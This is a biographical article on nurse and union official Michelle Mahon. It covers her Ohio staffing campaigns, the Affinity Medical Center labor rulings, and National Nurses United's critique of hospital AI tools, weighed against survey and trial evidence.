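# Michelle Mahon: registered nurse, union official and critic of AI in hospitals

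## From registered nurse to union official: what legal records and biographical notes show

Michelle Mahon is an American registered nurse and an official of National Nurses United (NNU), the largest union of registered nurses in the United States. Mahon works there on nursing practice, which covers what nurses may and must do, by which standards, and on whose judgment. The job has included artificial intelligence since at least 2024. Mahon argues that hospitals are using unproven software to replace nurses and overrule the ones who remain.

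A registered nurse (RN) holds a state license to assess patients and to plan and provide their care, and US law protects the title. On a hospital ward, the RN examines patients, gives drugs, watches for changes and records all of this in the chart. At the end of a shift, the RN does a handoff, which means passing the patients' care, and whatever the next nurse needs to know, to that nurse. How many patients one nurse can safely look after depends on their acuity, meaning how sick they are and how much nursing they need, so three stable patients may be less work than one who is struggling to breathe.

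The union first encountered algorithms through electronic health records (EHRs), the software in which hospitals now keep patient charts. Cathy Kennedy, a president of NNU, told Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, that the union's suspicions went back to the early 2000s. Kaiser Permanente, the health care company where Kennedy worked, introduced its record system in California in 2004. EHRs can help a great deal at handoffs, but the nurses objected when the software replaced conversation between staff, and when hospitals let it decide things that staff would otherwise decide, such as when a patient goes home or how many nurses a shift needs. Nobody marketed these systems as AI at the time, but hospitals have since added AI to them, mostly to predict which patients are at risk.

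In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), the union's executive director, Bonnie Castillo, told senators that NNU's members work mainly in acute care hospitals and were already feeling the effects of AI there. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional nurse's night shift, assembled from real nurses' experiences. The nurse deals with at least eight kinds of AI before morning and has spent the week trying and failing to find anyone with the power to override the scheduling system. These accounts bear directly on Mahon's job, which is to defend nurses' judgment.

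National Nurses United (NNU) has about 225,000 members. It was formed in 2009, when state nursing associations joined together, according to its *NNOC NNU 101*. Its affiliates include the California Nurses Association and the National Nurses Organizing Committee (NNOC), which organized nurses in Ohio. Besides pay, the union bargains over patient care, through committees on professional practice and a system for recording unsafe assignments. Its Nursing Practice division supplies the clinical arguments. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the division produced pamphlets on protective equipment and on the risks of a system for decontaminating used masks, according to a nurse's account in the union's magazine. Nurses handed them out around a hospital whose management wanted to reuse the masks.

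### Clinical background, Ohio campaigns and job title

Little about Mahon's clinical career is public. The linguist Emily M. Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna interviewed Mahon for their podcast in July 2024. The episode, *Chatbots Aren't Nurses* (Bender and Hanna, 2024), introduced Mahon as having over 25 years of experience as a registered nurse "in various settings", which puts the start of Mahon's nursing career no later than 1999. Neither the introduction nor the interview gives Mahon's specialty, clinical employers or nursing school. The 25 years may include union work, so Mahon may have spent less time than that at the bedside.

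By June 2008 Mahon was campaigning in Ohio for a legal limit on the number of patients per nurse. At a rally in Cleveland, Mahon said that some nurses had as many as 13 patients at one time and called for a standard of three to four, according to the left-wing newspaper People's World. A television report from the same campaign, *Ohio NNOC Demands Safe Staffing Legislation*, quoted "nurse Michelle Mahon of Cleveland" arguing that extra nurses would not raise the cost of care, because hospitals made more than enough money. Tiffany Himmelreich of the state hospital association replied that arbitrary ratios do not improve patient care.

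Nobody introduced that bill. Lawmakers instead passed a competing one, supported by the Ohio Nurses Association, under which hospitals write staffing plans with input from nurses. "One of the things the legislators were looking for was labor unity," Mahon told MedCity News, which described Mahon as a registered nurse working for the NNOC in Cleveland. By February 2017 Mahon was backing another attempt, from state senator Michael Skindell, and WOSU Public Media's *Bill Would Mandate Nurse To Patient Ratios In Ohio's Hospitals* (2017) now listed Mahon's employer as NNU. Skindell was still trying five years later. The version described in the Ohio House of Representatives' *Reps. Skindell, Ingram introduce Ohio Patient Protection Act* (2022) would base the limits on acuity, the seriousness of the patient's condition.

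This is probably the same Michelle Mahon who later spoke for NNU about AI and who appears as a union organizer in the legal case below, though no source says so outright. The name, the nursing license and the family of unions all match, and the 2017 report connects the Ohio campaigner directly to NNU. The organizer in the legal case worked for the NNOC at a hospital in northeast Ohio, the same part of the state as Cleveland. The link to the legal case is the weakest, because the rulings refer to Mahon only as an organizer or agent of the union and don't mention a nursing license.

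Sources differ on Mahon's job title. In June 2024, *Why nurses are protesting AI* (Healthcare Brew, 2024) gave it as assistant director of nursing practice. Less than four weeks later, Bender and Hanna used "Director of Nursing Practice", both when they introduced Mahon and when they signed off. NNU may have promoted Mahon in between, or someone may have left out "assistant". A March 2025 report (Euronews, 2025) gives no title, only "Michelle Mahon of National Nurses United". Mahon's exact title in 2025 and 2026 is therefore uncertain, though the department, nursing practice, is not in doubt.

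### The Affinity Medical Center case

The most detailed account of Mahon at work comes from a labor dispute unrelated to AI. It took place at Affinity Medical Center, which was a hospital in Massillon, Ohio, and part of the Community Health Systems chain. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organize in private companies, ruled on the dispute in *DHSC, LLC, d/b/a Affinity Medical Center and National Nurses Organizing Committee (NNOC)* (2015). The ruling includes the findings of Arthur Amchan, the administrative law judge who had heard the witnesses two years earlier.

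From early July 2012, the hospital allowed Mahon and other NNOC organizers into its cafeteria and some break rooms and conference rooms. On August 29, the nurses voted 100 to 96 to join the union, and a handful of disputed ballots did not change the result. The Board certified the union on October 5, but the hospital refused to bargain with it.

Ann Wayt, an orthopedic nurse, had worked at the hospital since 1987, apart from a layoff of about two years, and had a clean disciplinary record. She was one of three nurses whose reasons for supporting the union appeared on a campaign flyer the week before the vote. On August 28 she took charge of a confused patient with a broken hip. The hospital assigned other nurses as "sitters" to stay in the room and keep the patient from getting hurt. The next day, the day of the vote, one of the sitters complained about not being relieved on time and said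 that hardly anyone had come in to see the patient.

Susan Kress, the hospital's director of critical care services, reviewed the chart. Wayt had recorded a head-to-toe assessment at 9 a.m., about 15 minutes before the patient reached the ward. Managers decided that Wayt had invented the assessment and had not entered the room before noon. The judge found the claim about noon false, because uncontested evidence showed that Wayt was at the bedside at 10 and 11. A reviewer at the parent company first thought it "a weak case for termination without more information". The managers then sent more information, some of it wrong. By September 11 the company had decided to fire Wayt, although nobody had yet interviewed the nurse who relieved the sitter over lunch.

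Mahon became involved the next day. Managers summoned Wayt to a meeting, refused a request for a union representative, and threatened immediate dismissal if Wayt did not attend. (Under the Supreme Court's 1975 *Weingarten* decision, employees may have a representative at an interview that they reasonably fear will lead to discipline, but not at a meeting held only to announce discipline already decided.) Wayt contacted Mahon, who telephoned the head of human resources, and the hospital relented. It suspended Wayt at the meeting on September 13. Another union representative then secured time for a written defense, which Mahon wrote.

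The letter reached the hospital on September 19. In it, Mahon said that, according to Wayt, the relief sitter had gone to the restroom sometime between about 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., and Wayt had done the assessment while the sitter was away. Mahon could not name the sitter but gave a physical description. The judge wrote that an unbiased employer would have asked the sitter an open question about what happened. Kress instead asked whether the sitter had gone to the restroom, and the sitter said no. The judge could not tell whether to believe Wayt or the sitter, and did not decide whether the assessment took place. He also thought that Wayt might have taken shortcuts that afternoon, knowing that another RN was in the room.

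In the letter, Mahon left out the patient's name but gave the room number, the date, the admitting doctor's name and an account of the fall. She sent copies to other organizers and to nurses on the union's bargaining council. On September 24 the hospital's compliance officer, Patricia Kline, told Wayt and Mahon that this violated the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal medical privacy law. Two days later the hospital fired Wayt and reported her to the Ohio Board of Nursing, and its lawyer wrote to Mahon, permanently banning her from the premises.

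### Four rulings on the ban

On July 1, 2013, Amchan rejected the privacy defense on two grounds. The first was that Mahon had not violated HIPAA. Federal rules allow a hospital to disclose patient information for its "health care operations", which include resolving internal grievances. The government's explanation of the rules mentions disclosure to an employee's representative when the employee needs the information to show that an accusation is untrue. This fits a letter to management very well and the copies to colleagues less obviously, although those colleagues also had union roles.

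The judge's second ground, which did not depend on interpreting privacy law, was that the hospital was using the permanent ban to punish Mahon for defending Wayt. Kline conceded that nobody could identify the patient from the letter without other sources, and had told Wayt and Mahon that such a letter would normally lead to a verbal warning for an employee. The judge understood Kline to have testified that this letter deserved harsher treatment because it went to union representatives.

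On January 24, 2014, while the Board was still considering the case, a federal district court granted an injunction against the hospital, according to the NLRB's *Massillon, Ohio*. The court found reasonable cause to believe that Affinity had broken labor law by firing the nurse, limiting a union representative's access and refusing to bargain. Reasonable cause is a lower standard than a final finding, which came on April 30, 2015, when three members of the NLRB upheld the judge's decision. They ordered the hospital to lift the ban, offer Wayt her job back with lost pay, withdraw the report to the nursing board, and have the Board's notice read aloud to the nurses during working hours.

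However, the Board adopted only the second of Amchan's grounds on HIPAA. It expressly declined to decide whether Mahon's letter had broken the privacy law, and held that the ban was retaliation either way. Any claim that the case cleared Mahon of a privacy violation therefore rests on the judge's decision alone.

The hospital took the case to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost again in *DHSC, LLC v. NLRB* on December 20, 2019. The court's endorsement of the Board's decision was cautious. Chief Judge Merrick Garland called Kline's testimony ambiguous. Kline could have meant that the letter was worse because it went to union officials, or just because it went outside the hospital. The court had to decide whether the Board's reading was reasonable, and it found that it was. The evidence about Wayt's firing was much stronger. Another nurse facing similar allegations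 of skipped care and false charting had received only a warning, and the only other nurse whom Affinity had fired or reported to the nursing board for a first offense had photographed a dead patient while the patient's eyes were being removed.

By then Mahon had no hospital to return to, because Affinity had closed in March 2018. The court left the Board to decide how to carry out the order. The NLRB's case docket, *DHSC, LLC d/b/a Affinity Medical Center*, shows that compliance proceedings were still under way in April 2021 and now lists the case as closed.

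### Assignment Despite Objection

The same case produced a ruling on the Assignment Despite Objection (ADO) form, one of the union's main tools. A nurse uses the form to notify management in writing that an assignment puts patients at risk, most often because the unit has too few nurses. The nurse still takes the assignment. The form is a dated record of the nurse's professional judgment, made before anyone knows how the shift will turn out.

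Kress found some of these forms in a mailbox on January 3, 2013, more than three months after the ban on Mahon. A nurse in the intensive care unit testified that Kress first sent a colleague back to a different unit, which left one of the remaining nurses with three patients instead of the usual two. Kress then threatened to "smash it through your forehead" if anyone filled out another form, and began going through charts. After finding the signature of a prominent union supporter, Kress said writing this one up would be a lot of fun. Kress gave a milder account, but the judge did not believe it, partly because that morning's staffing figures contradicted the reason Kress gave for moving the nurse.

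Affinity argued that nurses should have reported their concerns through the hospital's own system. The NLRB found no evidence that they were neglecting that system or that the forms had harmed patients. The D.C. Circuit added that the law protects employees who raise safety problems together, even when they go around the chain of command. But the judge held that Affinity's chief nursing officer had acted legally in telling managers not to accept the forms at all. Under these rulings, a hospital may not punish nurses for filing an objection but doesn't have to act on one, which matters for any later dispute over who decides what is safe.

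## Union publications: remote care, electronic records and the 2024 AI survey

Mahon was publicly criticizing hospital software by July 2013, more than nine years before ChatGPT came out. On July 3, two days after Judge Amchan ruled in the Affinity case, Nurse Talk Radio ran a segment of almost 13 minutes with Mahon and another registered nurse, DeAnn McEwen. Hospitals across the country were starting to use electronic medical records, also called EHRs. In *Beware of Electronic Medical Records*, the program's executive producer, Pattie Lockard (2013), wrote that hospitals had not given nurses a say in the new systems, trained them or provided enough staff. Lockard's summary does not separate Mahon's points from McEwen's, so it is better evidence of what Mahon was working on than of Mahon's exact views.

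The complaint was already familiar in the union. In September 2009 the magazine *Registered Nurse*, now in the archive of National Nurses United, had described how nurses charting by menu sometimes find that no option fits the patient but have to pick one to get to the next screen. This puts a minor error in the chart, and any program that later reads the chart will treat the error as accurate. The article also warned that the records would help managers watch and control nurses.

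### Hospital at home

In early 2022, National Nurses United's magazine ran *Don't Try This at Home*, by Rachel Berger and Lucia Hwang, on what hospitals call "hospital at home" programs and the union calls "Home All Alone." A patient who would otherwise get a hospital bed goes home with an iPad and a smartwatch. Staff at a hub, possibly in another state, monitor the patient and send a nurse or a paramedic with extra training if someone needs to be there in person.

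A few hospitals had done something like this for decades. The programs spread after November 2020, when Covid patients were filling the wards and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the largest public insurance programs, began paying for home care at full inpatient rates. Hospitals normally have to provide nursing on the premises around the clock, with an RN immediately available. CMS's *Acute Hospital Care at Home Data Release Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that the waiver suspended both requirements. Berger and Hwang explained that no doctor or RN has to visit again after a first examination in person. The rules require two visits a day, which paramedics can make, and two sets of vital signs. In an emergency, help must arrive within 30 minutes, whereas a rapid response team on a ward can reach the bedside in seconds. Calling 911 satisfies the 30-minute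 rule.

Mahon, by then NNU's assistant director of nursing practice, told the magazine that these patients "effectively have to care for themselves" and that executives were using the programs to cut nursing budgets. Mahon also expected the programs to make it easier to close hospitals, especially those that lose money or serve people without private insurance, and said investors wanted fast expansion to recoup their costs. Stephen Parodi, an executive at Kaiser Permanente, gave some support to the worry about closures in 2021, when he said that about 65 percent of the cost of a hospital stay was fixed overhead and asked what would happen if the patient moved somewhere with lower overhead. The remark gives less support to Mahon's claim about nursing budgets, because Parodi was talking about overhead rather than nurses' pay.

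Evidence on safety was limited in 2022. Fatmeh Kalaveras, an emergency nurse at a Kaiser hospital, told Berger and Hwang about Covid patients who came back from home care with blue lips. By late October 2021 hospitals had treated 1,878 patients under the waiver, of whom 134 (about 7 percent) went back to a hospital building and eight (about 0.4 percent) died unexpectedly. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say whether those rates are good or bad.

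National Nurses United's *Medicare's Hospital at Home Program Is Dangerous for Patients* (2022) was more definite, saying that CMS should expect deaths and complications to rise. It relied mostly on studies of related problems. For example, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10 percent for every minute without CPR, so a 30-minute response looks very bad. A review of 50 charts from one home program found 14 adverse drug events among 11 patients.

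Supporters reply that such programs are not for patients likely to have a cardiac arrest. The American Hospital Association's *Extending the Hospital at Home Program* (2024) describes the right patient as medium-acuity and stable enough to be monitored safely at home. According to Henry's *Lawmakers extend CMS hospital-at-home waiver for five years* (2026), the American Medical Association adds that home care frees beds for people who can only be treated in a hospital, and that patients like it. Henry counted 366 approved programs in 37 states, up from 206 hospitals in 34 states when Mahon spoke to the magazine. Congress has extended the waiver to September 30, 2030.

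So far, studies have not found the rise in deaths that the union predicted. *Outcomes Associated With Hospital at Home vs Traditional Inpatient Stay* (Vakkalanka, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,174 Medicare patients treated at home with 11,697 similar patients treated in hospitals. The home patients were less likely to die during the stay or to visit an emergency department in the following 30 days. Readmissions did not differ significantly. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but doctors may also consider unrecorded ones, such as having a capable spouse, when choosing whom to send home, which could make home care look better than it is.

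Randomized trials avoid that problem, and their results are less favorable to home care but still reassuring. *Virtual healthcare compared to hospital care for acute and post‐acute illness* pooled 23 trials that reported deaths and found slightly fewer at home, though the difference could be due to chance. The odds of readmission within a month were an estimated 8 percent higher at home, but the plausible range ran from 27 percent lower to 58 percent higher, which could include a moderate harm. One trial supports Mahon's objection to remote care more directly. When doctors visited by video, about 20 percent of patients still needed an in-person visit at some point, according to *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals*, although safety was no worse overall.

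The union's answer to the good results, from its September 2022 report, is that the perfect patient for these programs is someone who doesn't need hospital-level care at all. If so, patients would do fine at home, and the problem would be that Medicare pays hospital rates for them. That is a serious complaint about billing, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the programs are killing people. None of these studies tested Mahon's separate forecast about closures.

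### The 2024 survey

In *Risky Business*, an article in the union's magazine, Hwang (2024) counted hospital at home among the programs that AI makes possible, because they rely on software to alert staff when something is wrong. By then NNU had asked its members about such software directly. Over 2,300 registered nurses answered its survey between January 18 and March 4, 2024. The union published the results that May in a release, *National Nurses United survey finds A.I. technology degrades and undermines patient safety*. Several of the percentages apply only to some of the nurses:

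| Nurses | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | They disagreed that they trust their employer to put patient safety first when bringing in AI | 60% |
| All respondents | Their employer uses algorithms on EHR data to score acuity | 50% |
| Those whose employers use such acuity scores | The score does not match their own assessment | 69% |
| All respondents | A computer generates their handoffs with the help of AI | about 12% |
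| Those whose employers use automated handoffs | The reports do not match their own assessment | 48% |
| Those in facilities where devices capture images and sound from patients | They cannot change the resulting assessments, such as pain scores | 29% |
| Those in facilities that score a patient's likely outcome, complications or progress toward discharge | They cannot change the scores | 40% |

The 69 and 48 percent figures each describe a subgroup. Of everyone who answered, they represent about a third (roughly 800 nurses) and about 6 percent (roughly 130 nurses). The release does not give the size of the last two groups. Hwang's article reported the 29 percent figure without mentioning its subgroup, so it reads as if almost a third of all the nurses were unable to overrule the software.

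Hwang explained that every four to five hours, the acuity software uses what the nurses have charted to predict the staffing that the next shift will need. A nurse with too many patients charts late, so the software underestimates the work. The next shift may then be short of nurses too, and they will also chart late. Some work barely counts even when nurses chart it on time. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse at Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco, teaches patients throughout their stay, but said that the system counts this only when a discharge is under way.

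This is a plausible account of how a hospital could end up understaffed without anybody deciding to understaff it, but the survey supports only part of it. Nurses reported a mismatch, which could mean that the score was too low, too high or too low on some days. The survey also doesn't establish whether the nurses or the software was right. Cathy Kennedy's statement in the release that the software underrates patients "on a daily basis, in unit after unit" goes beyond the published figures.

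Mahon's comments about handoffs have a similar gap. In *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*, Mahon pointed out to Shannon Firth that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had already warned that inadequate handoffs lead to medication errors, falls, surgery on the wrong part of the body and death. These warnings don't show that automated handoffs are worse than spoken ones, since people also forget to pass things on. The union relied on its members' experiences for that claim. Jeff Breslin, a nurse in Michigan with almost 30 years' experience, told Firth about walking unprotected into the room of a patient with Covid because the automated report had not mentioned the infection. Breslin thought a conversation with the previous nurse would have caught it, and it probably would have. Nobody in these accounts compared the error rates of automated and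 spoken handoffs.

Mahon attributed the lack of trust to the pandemic, which she said in the union's release had "destroyed nurses' trust in our employers." She added that hospitals had used the emergency to bring in untested technology for a staffing crisis they had created. If Mahon is right, the 60 percent figure measures nurses' feelings about their employers at least as much as their feelings about AI.

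### What other surveys found

A union's survey of its own members can show that a problem exists and roughly how nurses experience it, but not how common it is among American nurses. Several hundred nurses said that acuity scores contradict their assessments, and a hospital would be foolish to ignore that. But the respondents were about 1 percent of NNU's members, and the union did not say in its release how it recruited them or how many nurses did not respond. Nurses who are angry about software have more reason to answer. The union was also campaigning on the issue, and seven weeks after the survey closed, its California affiliate brought hundreds of nurses to a protest against AI outside a Kaiser conference in San Francisco.

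The AI Now Institute's report of November 2026 reached similar conclusions using different methods, but it is not a fully independent check. Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses, refined their list of AI tools at a workshop, and then examined three products in depth: Timpani for scheduling, Oxevision for monitoring patients and Epic for charting. The Chinese financial news service Gelonghui reported in *Some Unionized Nurses Say Hospital AI Tools May Be Making Things Worse* (2026) that the nurses were union members. The nurses said that Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for time off and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. Wells and Park cite the NNU survey in their first footnote, and they share the union's view that there is no shortage of nurses. In *Expanding our AI and healthcare portfolio*, the AI Now Institute calls its health research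 "independent, participatory, and action-oriented". The report adds detail about particular products, but its focus groups are too small to show much about how many nurses have these problems.

Wells and Park used a narrower definition of AI than NNU. They left out older scores that add up points by fixed rules and focused on systems that learn patterns from data. NNU's survey asked about "algorithmic systems", which could include both, so some nurses may have been complaining about rule-based software.

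The closest match from outside the unions is a 2026 survey by the nursing website Nurse.org. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports that 22 percent of nurses trusted AI tools to support safe care and 39 percent were unsure. It also reports that 19 percent thought nurses had a real say in choosing the tools. The survey supports NNU's finding that trust is low, but it also shows a large undecided group that the union's headline figure leaves out.

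Other surveys found much more positive views of AI. Incredible Health, a hiring company, found in its *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) that 44 percent of nurses use AI at work, up from 15 percent a year earlier, and that 86 percent of those users are satisfied. In McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, more than 80 percent of nurses said that AI can improve patient care at least somewhat, although only 16 percent said significantly. McKinsey's *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery* describes an earlier survey of 7,200 nurses, conducted jointly with the American Nurses Foundation. According to McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, 63 percent of them rated AI "very helpful" for summarizing notes and records, while 41 percent were "not at all" familiar with that use. These add up to more than 100 percent, so at least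 a few nurses gave both answers.

None of these organizations is neutral either. Nurse.org found that 25 percent of nurses use AI, while McKinsey found that more than three quarters do. Because the results differ so much, no single figure deserves much weight, including NNU's 60 percent.

But both groups of nurses may be right, because they were largely answering questions about different software. Incredible Health's nurses use AI mostly for documentation, teaching patients and looking things up, and a nurse can usually ignore a bad answer from a reference tool. NNU asked its members about scores and reports that employers build into the work, which a nurse may not be able to change and which may determine how many colleagues work the next shift. Mahon's criticism is mostly about this second kind of tool, so high satisfaction with the first kind is weak evidence against it.

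### The bill of rights and the precautionary principle

In spring 2024 NNU also published a "Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights", a set of principles for judging laws on AI in health care. According to Hwang, it lists seven rights: to high-quality nursing care from a person, to safety, to privacy, to transparency, to exercise professional judgment, to autonomy, and to collective advocacy for workers and patients. The document places the burden of showing that AI is safe on the companies that develop it and the hospitals that use it.

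This is the precautionary principle, the rule that whoever introduces a new technology must show that it is safe before using it. Bonnie Castillo gave the union's fullest account of it in a 2023 statement to senators, arguing that employers should have to prove each tool safe, effective and equitable for the specific patients and conditions of its intended use. Castillo also asked for a legal right for nurses to override AI, for developers and employers to be liable when it fails, and for unions to be able to bargain over whether a hospital adopts it. No testimony, regulatory comment or article under Mahon's own name has turned up, so the evidence for Mahon's views in these years comes from interviews and quotations.

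There is a good argument for this principle in hospitals, because patients rarely know that an algorithm is involved and can't easily refuse it, while the hospital gets the savings. Hwang makes the comparison with drug companies, which have to run trials before they sell a drug. The main argument against the principle is that waiting can also harm patients. If Medicare had waited for large American studies before paying for hospital at home, many patients who did well at home would have spent the pandemic on crowded wards. A trial comparing automated with spoken handoffs would apply the principle fairly, since it would count the mistakes of both.

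It's less clear that NNU would accept the result. Castillo wrote that no AI can be tuned finely enough to predict the right diagnosis or treatment for an individual patient, since every patient is unique. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* says that hands-on care "cannot and should not ever be automated". If NNU has already decided this, no trial could meet the burden of proof, and the precautionary principle amounts to a ban on some tools. There may be good reasons for a ban, such as the value of human company to someone frightened and ill, but safety data could not confirm or refute them.

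At a briefing for journalists on May 9, 2024, Mahon wanted people to ask "Why is A.I. here? Who is bringing it?" rather than concentrate on how to make it work. By contrast, the American Nurses Association, a professional body, calls for nurses to lead AI's development and treats knowledge of AI as a basic professional skill, according to HIT Consultant's report on its principles. The association also holds that nurses should have final authority over care decisions, and it rejects systems whose workings nurses can't understand.

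The two organizations agree on who should have the final say, and NNU's members have won that point in at least one hospital. When Keck Medicine of USC, in Los Angeles, introduced an acuity system called Clairvia, the nurses demanded to bargain and prepared to picket. Management then issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about how many hours of nursing a patient needs. The memo gives the nurses more authority than an Assignment Despite Objection form, which a hospital doesn't have to act on. Allysha Shin, an intensive care nurse there, told Hwang that it was now up to the nurses to enforce the memo.

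## Press interviews: safety, regulation and the replacement of nurses

In June 2024, a few weeks after NNU published its survey and its bill of rights, Mahon gave interviews to the trade publications Fierce Healthcare (*National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*) and Healthcare Brew. Her latest known press interview was with the Associated Press (AP) in March 2025. The fullest version of the AP's report is Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back*. Across these interviews, Mahon argued that nurses foresee a patient's decline better than any software, that regulators let untested software into hospitals, and that hospitals want it so they can replace nurses.

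### Nurses and early-warning software

Patients on ordinary wards can have abnormal vital signs for hours before their hearts stop or they need intensive care. Early-warning software in the electronic health record is meant to alert staff during those hours. It keeps recalculating a risk score from chart data such as heart rate, blood pressure and lab results, and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. Many of these programs look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals use programs that flag emergencies and trigger step-by-step care plans, according to *Nurses push back against use of artificial intelligence in hospital care*, a shorter version of the AP report in the Brookings Register.

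Mahon told Fierce Healthcare that no tool comes close to a registered nurse in accuracy or early warning: "We outperform them because we use knowledge and intuition." Nurses at the union's briefing in May 2024 explained that vital signs in children and old people may look acceptable until it is too late to save the patient, but a nurse may already have noticed that the patient looks different. Michelle Collins, dean of Loyola University's College of Nursing, told the AP that even the most sophisticated technology misses facial expressions and smells. A program can't take such signs into account unless someone has recorded them in the chart.

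But a nurse's worry does show in the chart. Nurses who are concerned about a patient take measurements more often and at different times, as University of Colorado Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* explains. The CONCERN Early Warning System (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) uses these patterns to produce a new risk score every hour, which the whole care team can see. Without it, much of this information goes unused. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that staff rarely look at the comments nurses leave in an EHR, and that the software has no equivalent of the colored sheet a worried nurse could put at the front of a paper chart.

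Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and colleagues tested CONCERN in a year-long randomized trial covering 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. They published the results in April 2025. The researchers randomized whole units instead of individual patients, so some care teams had the scores and others gave their usual care. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55 percent of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The adjusted reduction in the risk of death was 35.6 percent, according to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods.

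The researchers first reported that CONCERN shortened hospital stays by 11.2 percent, but in 2026 they corrected the figure to about 4 percent. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by about 25 percent, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed them among the outcomes that the system was supposed to reduce. Since fewer patients died, staff were probably moving sick patients sooner, but this explanation was made after the results were known.

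The CONCERN trial supports Mahon's premise but undercuts her conclusion. The software only works if nurses notice trouble before the vital signs show it, and apparently they do. Both groups of patients had nurses, though, and fewer patients died where the nurses also had the software. Mahon said in 2024 that claims of improved safety from AI were "not grounded in any type of evidence whatsoever." That was already too strong, because a 2022 study of TREWS, a sepsis alert, had covered 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals and found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. As *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out, the study did not randomize how fast clinicians responded, so the prompt ones may have been giving better care in other ways. The CONCERN trial avoided this problem because it was randomized.

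CONCERN can't be assumed to be typical, though. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomized trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration. With programs based on predictive models, the odds of death were an estimated 22 percent higher than with standard care, but the plausible range ran from 39 percent lower to 131 percent higher. The estimate did not include CONCERN, which mixed intensive care with ordinary wards. The range is too wide to establish whether the programs work, and a hospital that has bought a different alert can't rely on CONCERN's results.

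### Sepsis alerts and false alarms

Mahon has a much better case against a sepsis alert that many nurses work with, the one built into Epic Systems' EHR. When outside researchers tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations, it caught only 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alarms were correct.

Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on a common measure of how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The first version had scored 0.63. But results varied a lot between institutions, and staff still had to deal with many false alerts.

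Even those scores may overstate the model's accuracy. Researchers usually check whether each patient's highest score before sepsis begins was high enough, but a nurse has to respond to scores as they arrive. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated the results both ways for 31,951 hospitalizations. The second version scored 0.86 when they counted by patient, with 14.5 percent of its warnings correct, but 0.62 when they counted by individual prediction, with 4 percent correct. Many warnings were false partly because only 3.3 percent of the hospitalizations involved sepsis, and when a condition is that rare, even a good test will flag many people who don't have it.

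None of these studies compared how well nurses and the software predicted which patients would get worse. Mahon's claim that nurses outperform every tool is therefore unproven, even if it's plausible for the first Epic model.

False alarms also do more harm when nurses can't ignore them. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse at Dignity Health in Henderson, Nevada, told the AP about a new patient the computer had flagged for sepsis. The hospital's protocol called for an immediate large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart found that the patient was on dialysis, and too much fluid is dangerous for someone whose kidneys don't work. The supervising nurse told Hart to follow the protocol anyway, but a doctor stepped in and the patient got a slow infusion instead.

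The alert may well have been right, since dialysis patients get sepsis too. The danger came from the standard dose and a supervisor who would not let a nurse depart from it. At UC Davis Medical Center, nurses needed a doctor's approval to question the Epic model's results, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Healthcare Brew. Kaiser Permanente, whose AI conference the union had picketed, told Healthcare Brew that its AI tools "don't make medical decisions" and don't replace human assessment. That may be true of the software, but if a hospital requires staff to act on an alert, the alert in practice determines what they do.

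### What the FDA regulates

NNU wants a regulator to test and approve all AI in health care before hospitals use it, and to keep monitoring it afterward. Mahon told Fierce Healthcare that this happens only when software meets the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) definition of a medical device, and that the definition excludes many algorithms. Mahon doubted that approval was enough even for software that meets the definition, because the FDA was reviewing AI under a framework that predates it.

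Congress narrowed that definition in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and an outline by the training organization CITI Program describe:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from sources such as monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
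- It supports a clinician's decision and does not drive it.
- The clinician can understand the reasons for its recommendation.

Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software that meets all four criteria is exempt from the FDA's device requirements, both before and after it goes on sale.

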